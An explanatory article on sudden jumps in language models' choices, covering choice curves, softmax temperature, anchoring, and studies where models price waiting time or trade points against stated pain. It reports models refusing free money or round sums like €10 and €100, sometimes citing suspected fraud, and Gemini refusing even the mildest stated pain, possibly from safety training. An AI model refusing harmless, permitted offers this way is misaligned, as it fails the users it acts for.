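# Round numbers, planted numbers and familiar thresholds as causes of sudden jumps in language models' choices

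## Choice curves, switch points and how numbers reach a language model

Researchers who want to know what a language model prefers often offer it a sum of money or points and raise the sum gradually. The model tends to refuse every offer up to some amount and accept nearly every offer above it. The amount at which its answer changes may be a break-even point that the model reached by trading one thing off against another. The answer may also change there because the figure is round or famous, or because another number in the prompt shifted the answer towards it.

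In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes a split of 100 points and the other accepts or refuses it. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on a fixed schedule of offers from 10 to 50 points. In one version, a responder who refused received 40 points, and so gained by refusing any offer below 40. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B refused offers of 10 to 30 points but accepted 33 and 37, giving up 7 and 3 points respectively. R1-Distill, the only model in the group with special training in reasoning, refused offers up to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted 40 and above.

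Both models switched from refusing to accepting between two neighbouring offers. R1-Distill switched where accepting no longer lost it points. Qwen3-32B switched near a third of the total, which is roughly where people in such experiments stop refusing. All twelve models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and Bin Tareaf draws no conclusion from them about the largest systems.

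### The shape of a choice

A *choice curve* plots the probability that a model picks an option against the size of the cost or reward. The *switch point* is the amount at which the curve crosses 50%. *Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) measured such curves for six models from 2024 and early 2025. Each model acted as a user's assistant and answered yes or no to offers such as a refund in return for waiting an extra hour in a waiting room. The researchers tried 100 rewards between €0.10 and €1,000, with five repeats, and fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to the answers. They took the 50% point as the price of the inconvenience, following *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling and colleagues, 2024). The price of the hour's wait was €0.96 for Llama 3.3 70B, €5.32 for GPT-4o and €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

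A fitted logistic curve rises smoothly, so it hides two shapes that matter for interpreting a jump. A *step* is a lasting change in the choice curve at one amount, larger than the change in the amount would explain. A *notch* is a departure from the curve at one amount that disappears at the amounts on either side. A model that accepts €9 and €11 but refuses €10 has a notch at €10, which may barely change its fitted price.

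### From text to probability

A language model receives numbers as text. Software first splits the prompt into *tokens*, the units a model reads and writes. A numeral may be one token or several, and models differ in how they split it. The input also depends on how the experimenter words the amount. Cedro and colleagues wrote each reward as a number of euros followed by a number of cents, so a reward of €9.50 reached the model as the numerals 9 and 50 with words between them. The model has to compute that together they make slightly less than ten euros.

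The text that models learn from also treats small and large numbers differently. Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023) found that written English mostly spells out 1 to 9 as words and mostly uses numerals for 10 to 999,999. An offer that rises from 9 to 10 reaches a power of ten, gains a digit, and passes the point where writers usually switch from words to numerals. A jump in a model's choices at 10 could be related to any of these changes or to none of them.

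From the tokens in the prompt the model computes a raw score, called a *logit*, for every token it could produce next. A fixed rule, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities. It divides each score by a number called the *temperature*, takes the exponential and scales the results so that they add up to one. If only "Yes" and "No" are in play, the rule reduces to

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of yes − score of no) / T))

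where T is the temperature. A high temperature evens out the probabilities and a low one exaggerates whatever lead the top-scoring token has. At zero the model always produces the top-scoring token, however narrow its lead.

Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that this rule is mathematically identical to a standard economic model of choice, in which a person picks the option whose utility plus random noise is highest. The logits take the place of the utilities, and the temperature sets the amount of noise. A researcher can read the logits of an open-weight model and get the exact choice probability from one pass through the network, but for most closed models has to ask the same question many times and count the answers.

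The identity describes the choice rule, though, and doesn't specify what goes into the scores. A logit can reflect something like the worth of the offer, but it can equally reflect a tendency to say yes, to favour whichever option comes first, or to react to a particular numeral. Buchanan and Foster tested for one such influence with pairs of identical investment portfolios labelled A and B. An unbiased model would give each label half the probability. Nine of the twelve models they tested, all available in June 2026, gave one label more than 95% of the probability on average.

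The two-answer formula also fits a one-word reply better than a reply that follows a *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer. With a chain of thought, the temperature affects every token of the reasoning, so the choice curve is an average over many different texts that may lead to different answers. Cedro and colleagues found noisier boundaries in all six of their models when they asked for reasoning first.

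### Why a sharp flip needs no special cause

Suppose that a model's score gap between accepting and refusing grows with the logarithm of the offer x and equals zero at an offer of 10. Then

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b · ln(x/10) / T))

where b sets how quickly the gap grows. With b = 8, doubling the offer adds about 5.5 to the gap. Nothing in this formula singles out the number 10 as a numeral. It is simply the amount at which the offer is worth as much as the inconvenience, and it could as well have been 13.7.

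At T = 1 the model accepts an offer of 9 about 30% of the time and an offer of 11 about 68% of the time. At T = 0.1 it accepts them 0.02% and 99.95% of the time. This is because the odds of accepting an offer x equal x/10 raised to the power b/T, which is 8 at T = 1 and 80 at T = 0.1. Acceptance rises from 10% to 90% between offers of about 7.6 and 13.2 at T = 1, and between about 9.7 and 10.3 at T = 0.1. An experimenter who raised the offer one euro at a time at T = 0.1 would see an apparent sudden jump, although the switch point and the underlying scores are the same at both temperatures.

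The table shows the acceptance rates around the switch point, along with the rates under a step and a notch for comparison. The step adds 2 to the score gap at every offer of 10 or more. The notch subtracts 2 from the gap only at an offer of 10.

| Offer | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth curve, T = 1 | 14% | 30% | 50% | 68% | 81% |
| Smooth curve, T = 0.1 | under 0.01% | 0.02% | 50% | 99.95% | over 99.99% |
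| Step at 10, T = 1 | 14% | 30% | 88% | 94% | 97% |
| Notch at 10, T = 1 | 14% | 30% | 12% | 68% | 81% |

Someone who tried only 9 and 11 would miss the notch and could easily mistake the step for a somewhat steeper smooth curve. Having few repeats also makes the results harder to interpret. With only five trials per amount, a model with a true acceptance rate of 30% will refuse all five about one time in six, so an isolated block of refusals can be chance.

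Low temperature is not the main reason for the sharp flips in the published experiments. Cedro and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 1 and Bin Tareaf at 0.7, where the example above still gives a fairly gentle 23% at 9 and 75% at 11. Choices depend only on the ratio b/T, so a model whose scores respond strongly to the amount will flip just as sharply at ordinary temperatures. Models differ widely in how strongly their scores respond. Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between portfolios with stated returns and risks, and estimated how far one unit of utility moved each model's scores. The estimate was about forty times as large for Google's Gemma 4 31B (1.482) as for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B (0.039).

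If a model rates two portfolios equally and one is then improved by the equivalent of five percentage points of expected return, these estimates imply that Gemma 4 would pick the better one about 99.9% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B about 55% of the time. Estimated risk aversion, which is closer to a preference in the ordinary sense, varied less than fourfold across all twelve models. The steepness of a choice curve is therefore a poor guide to what a model values, and a model with steep scores will flip suddenly at its switch point, whatever that amount is.

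All twelve models in the same paper earned a perfect score for continuity, but this doesn't rule out sudden jumps. Buchanan and Foster moved one portfolio along a line from worse than a reference portfolio to better, and a model passed if it preferred the reference at some of the points they tried and the moving portfolio at others. A choice curve with a step or a notch in it would also pass.

### What surrounds the switch point

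Close to the switch point, the two scores are nearly equal, so a tiny change in the prompt can change the answer. Cedro and colleagues found an offer that Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted or refused depending on a single white space in the prompt, even at a temperature of zero. The most likely explanation is that the two scores were nearly tied. The extra space slightly changes the tokens, which changes the scores, and at zero temperature the model picks the higher-scoring option however small its lead.

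Irrelevant influences can also move the switch point. In the example with b = 8, a general lean towards "yes" that adds 1 to the score gap lowers the switch point from 10 to about 8.8. With b = 1, the same lean lowers it to 3.7. A price taken from a flat choice curve is therefore much easier to shift than one taken from a steep curve. Two models with different prices may differ only in how readily they say yes.

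Odd refusals deserve more attention when they occur far above the switch point. On the b = 8 curve, accepting has a lead of about 18 at an offer of 100, so a penalty of 2, which visibly lowers the curve at 10, would have no visible effect there. The model would refuse 100 only if something removed the whole lead. Real curves may be flatter, but the same reasoning applies. If a model readily accepts €90 and €110 but refuses €100, a near tie between two values can't be the reason. Cedro and colleagues found sudden refusals at €10, €100 and €1,000 in some of the models they tested.

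### Four sources of a jump

The steepness of a jump is weak evidence of its cause, so researchers have to look at where the jump falls, whether it reverses at higher amounts and whether it moves when the experimenter writes the number differently.

The simplest explanation for a sudden jump is that the value of the offer rises past the fixed value of the alternative, and the model switches at that point. Such a jump can occur at any amount, does not reverse, and moves when the stakes change. R1-Distill's switch at 40 points fits this description, although 40 is also a round number that appears in the game's rules. A comparison with the standard game, in which a refusal earns nothing, favours the simple explanation. Bin Tareaf finds evidence of anything like a preference only when a model has a threshold and that threshold moves with the incentive. R1-Distill was the only one of the twelve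 models to meet that standard.

A remembered threshold comes from the model's training text. The results of famous experiments, legal limits and customary prices appear there often, and a model can reproduce such a figure where it no longer makes sense. The jump then stays near the familiar figure even after the incentives change. Bin Tareaf interprets Qwen3-32B's flip this way, and the lost points support that interpretation. Some doubt remains because the jump fell between 30 and 33 and no offers in between were tested, so it is unclear whether the model was responding to a round number or to a third of the total.

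Round numbers themselves are the third possibility. People set targets at them and also use them as approximations. Winter, Woodin and Lorson (2024) give the example of a speaker who reports 200 people at a meeting, which listeners would accept if the true count were 197 or 204. They also found that round numbers are over-represented at larger magnitudes in two large collections of English. Shoppers respond to how an amount is written too, treating €4.99 as clearly cheaper than €5.00. A model trained on human writing could learn, for example, that ten euros is a real sum of money or that an offer of exactly €1,000 sounds like a trick. The first association would tend to produce a step at the round number, and the second a notch. Both effects should weaken when the same value is written in a form that isn't round.

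An *anchor* is a number in the prompt that shifts a later numerical answer or choice although it carries little or no relevant information. The term comes from experiments on people in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974). Participants estimated quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. For each quantity, they watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100, said whether the true value was higher or lower, and then moved up or down from that number to reach an estimate. The median estimate was 25 in a group whose wheel stopped at 10, and 45 in a group whose wheel stopped at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

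Later researchers measure the strength of such an effect with an *anchoring index*, which is the difference between the answers divided by the difference between the anchors. Here it is 20/55, or about 0.36. A value of 0 would mean that the wheel had no influence, and a value of 1 would mean that the estimates differed by as much as the wheel's numbers did.

Tversky and Kahneman also showed that people can supply their own anchor. They gave students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. Students who saw the product written from 8 down to 1 gave higher estimates than those who saw it written from 1 up to 8, and both groups' estimates fell short of the correct 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people multiply the first few numbers and then adjust too little from the partial result. An intermediate figure might conceivably act as an anchor in the same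 way when a language model writes out its reasoning.

*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) tested six small open models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B, on the wheel-of-fortune question, almost unchanged. The study computed the probability of every reply from 0% to 100%, rather than collecting answers, and compared the average after a low anchor with the average after a high one. Across a set of similar questions, the average mostly rose with the anchor, but the size of the increase differed greatly between models. The study used the wheel-of-fortune question itself only as a check and left it out of the overall results, because the models' training data may have included the famous experiment.

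In a yes-or-no choice, an anchor that stays the same throughout can shift the whole curve, including its switch point. It can also create a jump if the model compares each offer with the anchor and changes its answer once the offer passes it. Either way, the jump should move with the anchor when the experimenter changes the anchor but not the real stakes.

Changing the amounts can distinguish these explanations when a single schedule of offers can't. If every amount in the ultimatum game is multiplied by seven, the players divide 700 points and a refusal pays 280. A model that compares the offer with the payment for refusing should now switch at 280. A model that reproduces the human switch point of one third should switch near 233. If the roundness of 30 caused the original jump, the new one should come at a number such as 200 or 300, because 210, the scaled equivalent of 30, isn't especially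 round.

A change of wording can move a switch point even when the numbers stay the same. When Cedro and colleagues translated their waiting-room prompt from English into Dutch, the price for Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from €11.09 to €29.99, and the price for Mixtral 8x22B rose from about €8 to above €1,000. The offers were in euros in both languages. An experimenter who rewrites an amount and sees the jump move therefore needs a comparison prompt that changes the wording about as much but keeps the numeral the same.

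## Offers of €10, €100 and €1,000 that models turn down

Cedro and colleagues released *Cash or Comfort?* as a preprint in June 2025, and *Communications of the ACM* published it in 2026. They priced four discomforts, including the hour in a waiting room. In the other three, the model decided whether its user should walk extra kilometres to an appointment, wait longer for a food delivery with nothing to eat at home, or accept an electric shock at a given percentage of the user's pain tolerance. The table shows the fitted price of each.

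| Model | 60-minute wait | 5 km walk | Food 60 minutes late | Shock at 50% of tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €2.57 | €2.15 | €1.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €1.64 | €4.19 | €1.07 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €4.03 | €5.93 | €1.33 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €22.25 | €23.18 | €148.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.84 | under €0.10 | over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €8.57 | €52.47 | €4.77 |

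The highest price for an hour's wait is about 55 times the lowest. Some of the differences make sense as valuations. For example, every model except Mixtral set a higher price for an hour of hunger than for an hour in a waiting room with snacks. Mixtral's prices are harder to understand, because it accepted less than ten cents to leave the user hungry but refused up to €1,000 for the shock.

### Lines of refusal

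The researchers also varied the reward and the discomfort together and drew a heatmap for every pair of model and discomfort. Each cell shows how often the model accepted in five runs. If a model weighs money against time, a longer wait should require a larger reward, so the border between refusal and acceptance should rise as the wait gets longer. Most of the heatmaps have a sharp border, with refusals below it and acceptances above.

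Some of the models also turn down offers of €10, €100 and €1,000, which appear as horizontal lines of refusals when their choices are plotted. The lines are clearest for DeepSeek V3 on waiting time and for Llama 3.3 70B on food delivery. Mixtral 8x22B also has them on waiting time.

These refusals stay at the same reward across different waits, whereas a break-even point should move when the wait gets longer. They also occur far above the switch point. DeepSeek's price for an hour's wait was €1.82, so €10 is more than five times its price and €100 is about 55 times. Chance is unlikely to explain the refusals. A model that accepts an offer 90% of the time would refuse it in all five runs in only one cell out of 100,000, and each line of refusals runs through many neighbouring cells.

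The evidence is weaker at €1,000. This was the largest reward in the experiment, so a refusal there might be a drop at that amount alone or the start of a lasting reluctance to take large sums. Cedro and colleagues also describe the lines only from how the heatmaps look. They don't report how many offers a model refused at each power of ten, or how this compares with the offers just above and below.

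### A step at one euro

Llama's answers about waiting time are irregular in a different way. It priced an hour's wait at €0.96 in six versions of the prompt, whether the appointment was with a doctor, a lawyer or a hairdresser and whether or not the prompt mentioned the user's gender. But it also accepted waits of up to five hours for about €1. If €0.96 reflected the value of an hour of the user's time, the price for five hours should be considerably higher.

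The wording of the offers may also explain the flip. Just below one euro, the prompt offers "0 euros" and some number of cents, while from one euro upwards the first numeral is no longer zero. A model that always refused €0.91 and always accepted €1.00 would have a fitted price of about €0.96, midway between the two. Llama may therefore be responding to the change from "0 euros" to "1 euros", or to one euro as the smallest sum that counts as real money. Either way, the change is a step, because Llama keeps accepting higher amounts.

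The step doesn't occur with every prompt. Llama's price for the same wait was €1.72 in Dutch, €6.14 in French and above €1,000 in Chinese.

### Ten euros and zero cents

The refusals at powers of ten look like a reaction to round numbers, but the wording of the offers could also explain them. The researchers wrote an offer of €10 for an hour's wait as "10 euros and 0 cents for waiting 60 minutes", an unusual way to write a sum. The end of that phrase, "0 cents for waiting 60 minutes", would be a worthless offer on its own. A model that gave those words too much weight might refuse €10 because it partly treats it as an offer of nothing.

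Very few other offers on a logarithmic scale have this form. Cedro and colleagues state the spacing only for the runs behind the price table, where rewards rose from €0.10 to €1,000 in 100 steps. If these were 100 equal intervals on the logarithmic scale, each offer was 10^0.04, or about 1.096, times the one before. The offers on either side of €10 would then be €9.12 and €10.96, and those on either side of €100 would be €91.20 and €109.65. Of the 76 offers from €1 upwards, only the four powers of ten and €302.00, which is a whole number of euros only because of rounding, would come with "0 cents".

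If the heatmaps used a similar scale, roundness and the words "0 cents" almost always occurred together. The paper doesn't separate the two, so its results can't show which one the models reacted to.

Such a scale would still make it less likely that models refuse €10 because of the numeral 10 alone or because the number of euros gains a second digit there. The next offer would be "10 euros and 96 cents", which has the same numeral before the word "euros", so a model that refuses €10.00 and accepts €10.96 can't be reacting to either of these alone. The abrupt change at 10 and 100 in how some models represent numbers internally is also a less likely explanation, because a change that persists above 10 would more naturally produce a lasting shift in choices than a refusal at €10 only.

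The €1 offer also comes with "0 cents", but it is of limited use for checking whether that phrase causes refusals. Llama's price of €0.96 for an hour's wait suggests that it accepted "1 euros and 0 cents" there, so the phrase doesn't always lead it to refuse. But Llama's clearest notches are on food delivery, where its price was €4.19, so it would probably refuse €1 however the prompt expressed it. DeepSeek's price for an hour's wait is also above €1.

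Offers such as €9.00, €12.00 and €37.00 would be a much better test. If "0 cents" causes the refusals, a model with a notch at €10 should also refuse these offers, as long as they are well above its switch point. If roundness is the cause, the model should accept them but still refuse €10 when the prompt offers just "€10". A regression with separate terms for steps and notches could then estimate how much each cause contributes.

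### Free money and suspicion

The heatmaps show another break where the discomfort is zero. All six models turned down or undervalued free money in at least one of the four scenarios, and some refused €1,000 for waiting zero minutes. Accepting that offer takes none of the user's time, so no value placed on that time, however high, could justify a refusal.

When Cedro and colleagues asked for an explanation, the models often gave answers such as "It is suspicious that we are offered money at no waiting time". The same suspicion might explain the refusals at €10 and €100, since a stranger who offers exactly €100 for a short wait may sound more like a fraudster than one who offers €91.20.

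The models' explanations are weak evidence that something like a suspicion of fraud caused the refusals, because they came after the decisions. A model asked to justify a refusal can write a plausible reason that played no part in it. The waiting-room prompt also says that the user can delay the appointment "for some time" in return for a refund, and then offers money for a delay of zero minutes. A model might refuse simply because that offer doesn't fit the rest of the prompt.

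*AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*, a light-hearted paper by Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues, describes an agent that voiced suspicion before refusing an offer. They gave eleven AI agents the details of a credit card with $5 on it and told them to spend the money as they liked. Seven refused. One of these, running on Minimax 2.5, began its visible reasoning by calling the offer a scam attempt. Others refused because they don't handle card details or because they have no use for purchases. A free gift can therefore make a model suspicious, but the card details were a reason for suspicion that was absent from Cedro and colleagues' offers.

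People also distrust offers that are too good. Scientific American describes experiments in which Vonasch and colleagues presented more than 4,000 participants with offers such as payment for accepting a ride home, very high wages for construction work and surprisingly cheap flights. Beyond a certain point, a better offer made people less likely to accept. Vonasch suggests that people imagine hidden drawbacks when someone is generous for no apparent reason.

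If models distrust generous offers in this way, their acceptance rate should fall at some amount and stay low above it. Refusing €1,000 fits that pattern, but refusing €10 and accepting slightly more doesn't. Suspicion could explain the refusals at €10 and €100 only if the models distrust the form of the offer rather than its size. They might distrust the round sum or the odd phrase "and 0 cents", so the question from the previous section remains open.

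An experimenter could test for suspicion by giving a reason for the offer. According to the British Psychological Society's *Overly good deals put us off*, people were more interested in unusually cheap flights when they learned that the seats were uncomfortable. The waiting-room prompt could similarly explain that the clinic has overbooked and needs volunteers to wait. If the notches disappear with this sentence but remain with a neutral sentence of similar length, suspicion probably contributes to them. The zero-minute offer needs a different reason, such as a refund that every customer receives that day.

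### Reasoning before the answer

Cedro and colleagues repeated the waiting-time heatmaps with a prompt that asked the models to reason before answering. The refusals at powers of ten became much weaker in DeepSeek and Mixtral. The refusal of free money disappeared in DeepSeek and GPT-4o and became weaker in Llama, Mixtral and Claude. The border between refusal and acceptance became noisier. The price of an hour's wait fell in all six models, including a drop from €7.95 to €0.55 in Mixtral.

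Models refuse less often when asked to reason first. This fits better with a quick reaction to the words or numerals in the prompt, which the model overrides once it has written something about the offer, than with a considered conclusion that the offer is a trick. If the models refused because they had thought the offer through, asking them to reason first should preserve the refusals or make them more common.

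Reasoning before answering removes the notch, but this doesn't show whether the quick reaction is to the wording or to the round number. A model that reasons about "10 euros and 0 cents" may well begin by restating the offer as €10, so the odd phrase appears only once, further back, in the text before the final answer. If restating the offer removes the notch, the wording probably caused it. But the reasoning may also compare the money with the wait, which could equally override a reaction to a round number. The paper has no analysis of the reasoning texts that would distinguish the two explanations.

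The extra noise doesn't explain the weaker notches well. Noise makes answers less predictable near the border, where the scores for yes and no are close. To weaken a notch far above the border, it would have to turn refusals at €10 into acceptances while leaving most acceptances at the amounts on either side unchanged.

Since this comparison covered only waiting time, it leaves open whether reasoning also removes Llama's notches on food delivery.

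### How a fitted price hides a notch

The price table gives no hint of the refusals at powers of ten. To get each price, Cedro and colleagues fitted the curve

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b · log₁₀ x)))

where x is the reward in euros, b sets the steepness and a shifts the curve left or right. With only these two numbers to adjust and b above zero, the curve can rise only once, from near zero to near one. It can't dip at €10 and recover afterwards.

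The usual way of fitting such a curve chooses a and b to make the observed answers as probable as possible. The result always satisfies two conditions:

Σ (y − P) = 0 and Σ (y − P) · log₁₀ x = 0

Each sum covers all the answers, and y is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a refusal. Under the first condition, the curve must predict the same total number of acceptances as the model gave. An extra refusal at €10 lowers that total, and the curve matches it mainly by moving to the right. The second condition then makes the curve flatter.

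To work out the size of the effect, suppose that an invented model refuses every offer up to €1.74 and accepts every offer from €1.91 upwards, on the scale of 100 equal intervals. Its fitted price is €1.82, the same as DeepSeek's price for an hour's wait. The table shows how the fit changes if the model also refuses certain larger offers in all five runs.

| Extra refusals | Fitted price | Fitted acceptance rises from 10% to 90% between | Fitted acceptance at €10 |
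|---|---|---|---|
| None | €1.82 | €1.74 and €1.91 | 100% |
| €10 | €2.00 | €1.02 and €3.90 | 99.5% |
| €10, €100 and €1,000 | €2.36 | €0.38 and €15 | 85% |

With a notch only at €10, the price rises by about 10%, or one interval on the scale. The fitted curve gives a 99.5% chance of acceptance at €10, which the model always refuses. From the curve alone, the model would seem to switch gradually from refusing to accepting between €1 and €4, but it actually switches between two neighbouring offers and has an unrelated gap at €10. Three notches move the price further and make the curve much flatter still.

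The error margins in the paper don't reveal the problem either. Cedro and colleagues drew 2,000 random samples from the answers, fitted a curve to each and reported how much the price varied. That variation shows how precisely the data determine the 50% point of an S-shaped curve, but not whether such a curve suits the data.

The runs behind the price table may not have included €10 at all. If the 100 steps were 100 separate offers from €0.10 to €1,000, the offers closest to €10 were €9.55 and €10.48. Llama's price of €0.96 fits the scale that includes €10 slightly better, because on the 100-offer scale the midpoint between the two offers around €1 would be €0.98. Either way, a study that looks for notches has to choose its amounts deliberately and report the raw acceptance rate at each.

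### Newer models and offers in half-dollar steps

*A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tests five newer models on the waiting-room question: GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Mistral Large 3 and two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Three of the four researchers also worked on the earlier study.

The new prompt kept the old format for offers, now with a number of US dollars and a number of cents. Each prompt placed the user in one of 193 countries. The 49 offers were evenly spaced from $1 to $25, and the researchers ran each prompt five times at temperature zero.

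Average income accounted for more than 80% of the variation in the fitted prices of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 across users' countries, of which there were 113. A fixed preference for certain round numbers couldn't produce this pattern, so these models' switch points depend at least partly on what an hour is worth.

Mistral Large 3 was much less stable. With the original prompt and one paraphrase, its average price for each continent was between about $9 and $18. With a second paraphrase, its price was $25 for all 193 countries. That paraphrase mentioned the wait before the money and dropped the word "reward", among other changes, and the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered. He and colleagues recorded every price above $25 as $25, so this result isn't evidence that the model favors a round number. Its real switch point under this prompt could be anywhere above the highest offer.

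He and colleagues fitted the same kind of logistic curve and compared the resulting prices, but did not examine notches. They plotted the raw share of yes answers at each amount only for users in China, so their results don't show whether newer models still refuse round sums.

The answers they collected could help settle the question, though. The offers are 50 cents apart, so "0 cents" appears in every whole-dollar offer, not just at powers of ten. If that phrase puts a model off, acceptance above the switch point should dip at every whole dollar and recover at every half. If the model reacts to $10 as a round number, acceptance should dip at $10 but not at $9 or $11. A dip that recurred for users in dozens of countries would be hard to attribute to chance, even though repeated runs at temperature zero add little information. The offers stop at $25, so they can't show what happens at $100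 or $1,000.

The $25 upper limit may depend on how models treat round numbers. He and colleagues based it on a trial with offers of $20, $30 and $40 in ten countries. Four of the models mostly accepted at $20 and reached their highest acceptance rate at $30, while Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted less often and did not accept more often above $30. All three offers were multiples of ten ending in "0 cents". If Claude Haiku 4.5's acceptance rate drops sharply at such amounts, the trial would have made it look more reluctant than it is, and an offer of $31.50 might have had a different result.

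## Points given up once a stated pain reaches a certain level

Offers in euros have no natural upper limit, so a model that treats €10 or €100 as special must have learned to do so in training. But when a prompt uses a rating from 0 to 10, the prompt itself sets a bottom and a top, and therefore a middle. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* used such ratings in November 2024 to test whether language models would give up points in a game to avoid a stated pain or gain a stated pleasure. Several models changed their answers abruptly at one level of intensity. These results describe models from 2024, and their developers have since released newer ones.

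### The game

The model chooses 1, 2 or 3, receives that many points and is told to maximise its points. In the pain version, choosing 3 also brings "a momentary feeling of pain" of a stated intensity. In the pleasure version, choosing 2 brings a momentary feeling of pleasure. In both versions, choosing 2 instead of 3 avoids the pain or gains the pleasure but gives up one point. Choosing 1 is never sensible, because 2 earns more points without adding pain or reducing pleasure.

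Keeling and colleagues stated the intensity either as a number or as a verbal label. The numbers were whole numbers from 1 to 10, on a scale they defined with 0 as no pain and 10 as the worst pain imaginable, much like the rating scales in hospitals. The eight labels ran from "extremely mild" to "extremely intense", followed by "excruciating" for pain or "exhilarating" for pleasure.

Each of the nine models answered each prompt 50 times at a temperature of 1, for a total of 500 numerical and 400 verbal runs per model in each version of the game. When the prompt mentioned neither pain nor pleasure, every model chose 3 in all 50 runs.

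### Switches on the numerical scale

The table gives the percentage of runs in which a model chose 3, and so maximised its points, at each stated intensity.

| Model and feeling | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, pain | 100 | 100 | 30 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, pain | 96 | 100 | 40 | 22 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
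| Command R+, pain | 98 | 98 | 98 | 100 | 86 | 24 | 34 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini, pain | 28 | 30 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, pain | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 96 | 88 | 64 | 68 |
| GPT-4o, pleasure | 100 | 96 | 100 | 96 | 40 | 32 | 4 | 18 | 2 | 6 |
| Command R+, pleasure | 42 | 76 | 74 | 66 | 30 | 46 | 34 | 22 | 18 | 0 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o switch between pain levels 2 and 3, and Cohere's Command R+ switches between 5 and 6. For pleasure, GPT-4o and Command R+ switch between 4 and 5. The paper locates its switch points with a fitted logistic curve, which can put them at somewhat higher levels. For GPT-4o and pleasure, fitting the curve to the counts gives a switch point of about 5.4, although the model already chose the pleasure in 60% of runs at level 5.

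Three of these five switches fall next to 5, the middle of the scale. If a switch were equally likely to fall in any of the nine gaps between neighbouring levels, this would happen about 8% of the time. This is weak evidence that the midpoint matters, especially because the five switches come from only three models. The top of the scale seems to matter even less. No model switches on reaching 10, and the clearest change there, in Command R+'s response to pleasure, continues an existing trend.

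Command R+ chose a pleasure of 1 in 58% of runs, but pleasures of 2, 3 and 4 in only 24% to 34%. The wording may explain this, because the prompt offers a pleasure "ranked 1", which in everyday English means the best of its kind. The pleasure prompt also lacks the phrase "on a scale of 0-10", which makes the intended meaning clearer in the pain prompt.

Llama 3.1 405B always chose 3 despite the pain up to level 5. Above that it gradually chose 3 less often, but it still did so in about two thirds of runs at levels 9 and 10, so it had no switch point on the scale. Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided pain and passed up pleasure in every run, whatever the intensity, and Google's older PaLM 2 did the same in all but a handful. Keeling and colleagues suggest that safety training may have taught Gemini to avoid anything that resembles harm. The ratings started at 1, so Gemini may have reacted to the mere mention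 of pain, or it may have treated even the slightest pain as worse than losing a point.

A model may represent the stated intensity of pain internally even when its choice curve is flat. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) gave the same prompts to Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model from 2024, which avoided pain almost completely at every intensity. A linear formula could still estimate the numerical pain rating from values that the network computes at the last token of the prompt, and it explained up to 80% of the variation. They fitted and scored the formula on the same small set of prompts, so 80% is probably too high, but Gemma may well have represented how much pain the prompt described.

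### Switches between words

The next table gives the same percentages for the verbal scale. The last column combines "excruciating" pain and "exhilarating" pleasure.

| Model and feeling | Extremely mild | Very mild | Mild | Moderate | Intense | Very intense | Extremely intense | Last label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, pain | 100 | 100 | 100 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Command R+, pain | 86 | 98 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 98 |
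| GPT-4o, pain | 10 | 22 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, pleasure | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 30 | 6 | 0 | 54 |
| Command R+, pleasure | 84 | 92 | 100 | 96 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| GPT-4o mini, pleasure | 98 | 74 | 38 | 56 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Each prompt contained only one of the eight labels and didn't indicate how many there were or that "intense" began the upper half. A jump on this scale therefore has to come from the label itself, not its position in the list.

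All three models that switched on the pleasure scale have their largest jump at the word "intense". GPT-4o, for example, never chose "moderate" pleasure but chose "intense" pleasure in 70% of runs. On the pain scale, the models switched at different words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched between "mild" and "moderate", while Command R+ accepted "intense" pain in every run and "very intense" pain in only 10%. It is hard to say whether any of these jumps is a step in the strict sense, because nobody has measured how much worse "intense" is than "moderate" for these models.

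Answers that don't follow the order of the labels are better evidence that wording matters. Command R+ almost always avoided "extremely intense" pain, but went back to choosing 3 when the pain was "excruciating". Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, refused to play in 38 of 50 runs with "extremely intense" pain but in only 4 with "excruciating" pain. Keeling and colleagues think the models may not have recognised "excruciating" as the strongest label. Results on the numerical scale support this explanation, because Command R+ avoided pain in every run at levels 9 and 10.

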